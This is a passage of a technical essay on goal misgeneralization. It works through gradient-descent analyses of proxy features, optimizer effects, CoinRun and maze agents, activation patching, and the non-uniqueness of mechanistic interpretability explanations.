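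$$p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. With very small steps, the two combinations of weights change independently:

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(a+b)}, \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

If both weights start at zero, the solution is

$$a+b = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad a-b = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

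The table gives the weights for $p = 0.9$.

| Training time $t$ | Intended weight $a$ | Proxy weight $b$ | $b/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The proxy's weight rises towards $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.10, and never falls. Its relative influence shrinks only because the intended weight keeps growing logarithmically. At that rate, the ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended weight, $b/a$, would not fall to 0.01 until about $t = 10^{48}$. At the start, every example affects the weights equally, so the 90% of cases in which the proxy works outweigh the others. Once the learner classifies everything correctly, the loss is small, and so are the later corrections.

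This learner makes no mistakes on the four combinations it was trained on, because $a - b$ is always positive. Its reliance on the proxy becomes visible when the proxy is stronger than in training. At $t = 100$, the learner mislabels examples whose proxy points the wrong way with more than 3.8 times its training strength.

The case also shows the difference between what the data identify and what gradient descent selects. When $p = 1$, the data do not determine the division between $a$ and $b$, but gradient descent makes them equal. For any $p$ between one half and 1, the data show that the label follows $C$, but $b$ is positive at every finite time. $b$ stays at zero only when $p$ is one half.

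Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect in neural networks. They took balanced sets of images and duplicated the ones in which the proxy agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication adds no new kind of example, so the balanced and unbalanced sets contained the same evidence about which feature was reliable. The networks trained on the unbalanced sets were still more vulnerable to changes in the proxy.

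They describe a second problem, which longer training can't fix. Suppose training has converged on the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a margin of at least 1. With real images, fitting more examples takes larger weights. Using the proxy for most examples, and small weights on the intended features for the few exceptions, can therefore require smaller total weights. If $r$ is the ratio of the weight size needed for the exceptions to the size needed for all the examples, the proxy's weight is at least about $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.01$, this is 0.8. Reversing the proxy then shifts the output by 1.6, enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1.

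### How the training method changes the result

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for a small neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a sample of the data. The label indicates whether two input bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of cases.

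Suppose $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. After roughly as much training as the network would need to learn the two-bit rule if the third bit were absent, its accuracy approaches 100% where the third bit is right and 0% where it is wrong. The network quickly learns to rely on the third bit because doing so takes only a linear rule. It then classifies most examples confidently, so those examples stop contributing to the updates and the network barely learns the two-bit rule.

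The theorem doesn't cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 2% of CoinRun levels that made such a difference. In simulations with fixed shares, the network did learn the two-bit rule later if the share was large enough, although some of its neurons went on responding to the third bit. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with an idealized single neuron. If the intended feature's weight starts at $s_0$, it overtakes the proxy's at about

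$$\tau = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

With $s_0 = 0.01$, this gives 13 units of training time when exceptions make up 10% of the data, 59 when they make up 1%, and 404 when they make up 0.1%. All three data sets identify the rule equally well.

A proxy can also win because it is more prominent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a simplified, nearly linear model of training. If the proxy has strength $\beta^s$ and agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of cases, and the intended feature has strength $\beta^c$, the network learns the proxy faster at first when

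$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

A proxy that is right 90% of the time starts with an advantage over the intended feature if it is more than 1.25 times as strong.

Changing the optimizer can change what a network learns from the same data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. The intended feature was complex and always right, while the proxy was simple and had a correlation strength of 0.9. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the proxy. Those trained with Adam made more use of the intended feature and were significantly more accurate in the test. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps can also help. In one experiment, a large update reset a neuron's growing use of the proxy, presumably after the network had misclassified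 some exceptions.

More data may help too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the proxy rule, and the proxy is wrong in 2% of cases. Recording which cases are exceptions takes about 0.14 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 7,100 examples. If the proxy is never wrong, its description stays shorter however much data there is. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. That is encouraging, but the theory describes an ideal compressor, and the XOR theorem shows that gradient descent can lag behind what its data would justify.

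### Intended behaviour without a guarantee

The same leanings can produce the intended behaviour even when the data don't require it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks that could classify images by a handwritten digit or by a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD's simplicity bias favoured the digit, and SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features more evenly. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. A designer who can make the intended feature more prominent than the alternatives may therefore succeed even with incomplete data.

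Other examples are the CoinRun agents that collected coins everywhere after training with coins only near the end of levels, and Brown and Young's maze agents, which had coherent preferences. These successes are evidence about how networks generalize, but they can't be derived from a theorem about the data, and a different network or optimizer might not produce them.

### Pixels in place of variables

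The theorems start from a list of variables, such as the coin's position and the wall's position. A network receives pixels or tokens and may divide them into different variables.

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line. It then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looks like a choice of colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the behaviour and traced it to the colour channel through which the agent had learned to detect its goal. Each pixel on a screen has red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that detects the yellow line through the green channel may therefore miss a red line, while one that uses the red channel could still detect it. Training does not determine which channel the agent uses, and a graph with one node for colour and one for shape cannot represent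 the difference.

A mixed input can even make a learner depend on something that had no correlation with the label. Suppose one input is $y$ and another is $y + s$, where $s$ is 0 throughout training. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are one half on each input, so the output is

$$\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 (y + s) = y + \tfrac12 s.$$

If $s$ later becomes $-3$, an example with $y = 1$ gets an output of $-0.5$ and the wrong label. Nagarajan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added a line to one colour channel of every training picture, whatever its label. Making the line brighter at test time lowered a network's accuracy by at least 27%. There was no confounding or selection, so a search for spurious correlations would have found nothing to fix.

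The theorems require the right variables, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that learning these from data is itself non-identifiable without additional information. If size and brightness are independent and have the same Gaussian distribution, their sum and difference are also independent and Gaussian, so the data don't show which pair is real. This is why masking methods for imitators depended so heavily on how well an earlier step had separated the factors.

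### Goals that depend on the situation

Asking whether the agent's goal is the coin or the wall assumes that it has a single goal. Dorn and colleagues suspected that small features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, and a maze study from the same year supports this.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that had learned to find cheese near one corner. In 5,000 new mazes, the agent reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner where cheese used to be. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the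 pursuit of it.

If so, two experimenters could move the cheese and reach opposite conclusions, one by leaving it close to the agent's path and the other by putting it far away. Brown and Young found coherent preferences, but that doesn't rule this out, because they calculated each preference from 100 mazes. An agent that always took the nearer of two objects could appear to have a steady, moderate preference.

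A causal model can represent such an agent by letting the objective depend on the context. The designer then needs to know which contexts matter and have evidence that separates the features in each one.

### Intervening inside the network

The causal graph of CoinRun describes levels, coins and rewards, but if the agent has a goal, that goal is a cause of its movements and lies somewhere in the network's computation. An observer who wants to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations has good reason to look for it there.

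Networks are unusually easy to intervene on because an experimenter can record every internal value, set any of them and rerun exactly the same case. This makes it easy to compute counterfactuals that no medical trial could provide. In *activation patching*, the experimenter saves some internal values from a run on one input and inserts them while the network processes another. If the output changes to match the one from the first run, those values carried information that the output depends on.

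*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related intervention on an agent that pushes boxes. Researchers trained small classifiers to read planned moves from the agent's internal values, then added the corresponding patterns to those values. For example, they could mark squares on a short route as ones the agent would never enter. These additions changed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes. This is good evidence that the agent has an internal plan, but it doesn't identify the objective behind that plan.

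The method can also give a null result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers moved the goal or the agent in a grid world and patched the resulting internal values into GPT-OSS-20B, one layer at a time. The model's action did not change in any of the 456 runs. This doesn't show that the model had no representation of the goal, because the relevant information may have been spread over several layers. The action also stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control where it was supposed to, but a patch with no effect would pass that control too.

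Intervening on an agent's internals doesn't remove the need for levels that distinguish between its possible goals. For example, part of a CoinRun agent might be active whenever the end of a level is on screen. If the experimenter only uses levels with the coin at the wall, patching that part may make the agent run to the right, but the experimenter still can't tell whether the part represents the coin, the wall or a direction.

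### Many explanations that pass the same tests

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network runs and where. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass its standard tests. They trained a network to compute whether two bits differ. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to check the possible explanations one by one.

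One common strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Another common strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that respond to interventions just as the algorithm's variables would. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

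Different algorithms can solve the task. One computes "A or B, but not both", and another computes "A without B, or B without A". A single neuron may also have several readings that fit every input. If its value is $A + B$, it tests for "A or B" when anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and for "A and B" when the threshold is 1.5.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. No network in these comparisons had exactly one circuit interpretation.

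*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) generalizes the problem. Matching an algorithm to a network requires a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal values. If the translation can take any form, a successful match gives no information about the network. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about how networks encode information, much as they need causal assumptions to draw causal conclusions from correlations. *Position* (2026), which addresses research standards, argues that interpretability papers should state such assumptions and test at least one of them.

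Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is pragmatic: an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. Wu and others gave this reply when critics argued that their method might act through pathways the network doesn't normally use. Stricter tests could require an explanation to account for every internal state and justify whatever it leaves out, or could combine several kinds of evidence. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that intervening on single components restored identifiability in its own example. Large models might behave differently from toy networks, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

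The pragmatic reply is convincing for some disagreements about goals. Two explanations may place "go to the coin" in different neurons but make the same predictions about where the agent will go whenever the coin moves. For a designer's purposes, they describe the same objective. An explanation on which the agent seeks the coin and one on which it seeks the wall describe different objectives, and a test that both can pass isn't enough to tell which is right.

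### What the account can still claim

Defenders of the causal account can answer that it states only what training must supply and was never meant to predict the result. The wording of the theorems supports this answer. Friedl and colleagues prove only that training in an ambiguous environment *may* result in goal misgeneralization, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues set conditions on the training levels and their rewards. Without levels that distinguish between the goals, success depends on the learner's inductive biases, regardless of which optimizer is used.

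Interventions can identify the objective and also keep a learner from relying on a proxy. In the linear case, a few exceptions are enough to show which feature the label follows, but a proxy randomized independently of the label also gets no weight at any point in training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that their linear classifiers don't rely on the proxy once both kinds of imbalance are gone. A designer who can randomize a suspected proxy should therefore do so in most of the data, rather than add only enough exceptions to make the objective identifiable.

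This defence weakens the causal account as an explanation of particular failures. With the same graph and data, SGD can produce a network that relies on the proxy while Adam produces one that mostly ignores it, so the graph alone can't explain why the first network went wrong. The defence also leaves the designer to choose the variables. Surplus keys and a brighter line both caused failures without any spurious correlation, so a requirement to break such correlations would not have addressed either.
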